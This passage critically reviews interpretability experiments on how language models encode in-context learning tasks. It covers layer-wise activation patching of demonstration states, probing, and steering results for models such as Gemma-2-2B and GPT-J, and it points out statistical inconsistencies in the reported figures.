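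They ran ten prompts for the capitals task and averaged the hidden states at each demonstration token. Then they put these averages into a word-repeating prompt, at all the demonstration tokens of one layer, and counted how often the model wrote the new word in capitals. These are the results by layer, with the 28 layers numbered from 0:

| Layer | 0 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 20 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
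| Switched to capitals | 5% | 15% | 96% | 60% | 30% | 18% | 10% | 8% | 5% |

The result at layer 8 comes from 50 prompts and has a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 99%. The results at other layers supposedly come from ten prompts each, but ten prompts can't give rates such as 18% or 5%, and the description of the method mentions only layers 8, 12, 14 and 16. The high rate at layer 8 is therefore much better supported than the exact shape of the curve around it.

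Cheng and Zhang interpret the peak as the point where the model has finished encoding the task in the demonstrations and begins to pass it on to the question. The fall after layer 8 fits this account, since changing the demonstrations comes too late once the question's hidden states have taken in the task. But the low rates before layer 8 don't show that the task is missing there. Replacing all the demonstration states at layer 0 with those of a single capitals prompt would be almost the same as replacing the demonstrations themselves, so the model should switch nearly every time. The averaging probably explains why it didn't. At layer 0, averaging over ten prompts blends ten unrelated words, but by layer 8 the states share more features that survive averaging.

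Replacing only the answers in the demonstrations worked 94% of the time, and replacing only their inputs never worked. This is evidence that the model uses the replaced states, because it switched tasks to match them. But the evidence covers few tasks. Of the 56 ordered pairs from eight tasks, replacement worked at least half the time for only seven, all between writing in capitals, repeating a word, counting its letters and doubling a number. Cheng and Zhang report an average of 16.7% over all pairs, but their printed results for the individual pairs average 12.3%.

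Cheng and Zhang contrast these results with those from probing. From layer 4 onward, a simple classifier identified the task from the last demonstration token with 100% accuracy. Yet replacing the state at that token alone did not change the task at any layer, and setting it to zero at layer 14 left the model's accuracy at 100%. The model can do without the task information at that token because the other demonstrations contain it too.

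Cheng and Zhang also had no success with the first token of the question, and they conclude that changing a single position fails. That conclusion is too general, because they didn't patch the position right before the answer. Gupta and colleagues changed only that position, and from the transition onward this was enough to make the model answer with the other task's labels.

The layer at which the demonstrations stop mattering also varies by model and task. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers too, removing attention heads after layer 16 still reduced the effect of false labels, so some heads after that layer were copying from the demonstrations.

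Billa tested Gemma-2-2B, as did Cheng and Zhang. Steering towards a word worked best at layers 22 to 24 of 26, while swapping the task worked best at layer 8, though it succeeded in only four of ten trials. These results are compatible because a vector that points towards an output word only has to persist until the unembedding, while a change to the demonstrations has to come early enough for later layers to use it. At layer 8, the logit lens gave no correct answers on any of Billa's tasks, so a search that relied on it would have ruled out the best layer for swapping the task.
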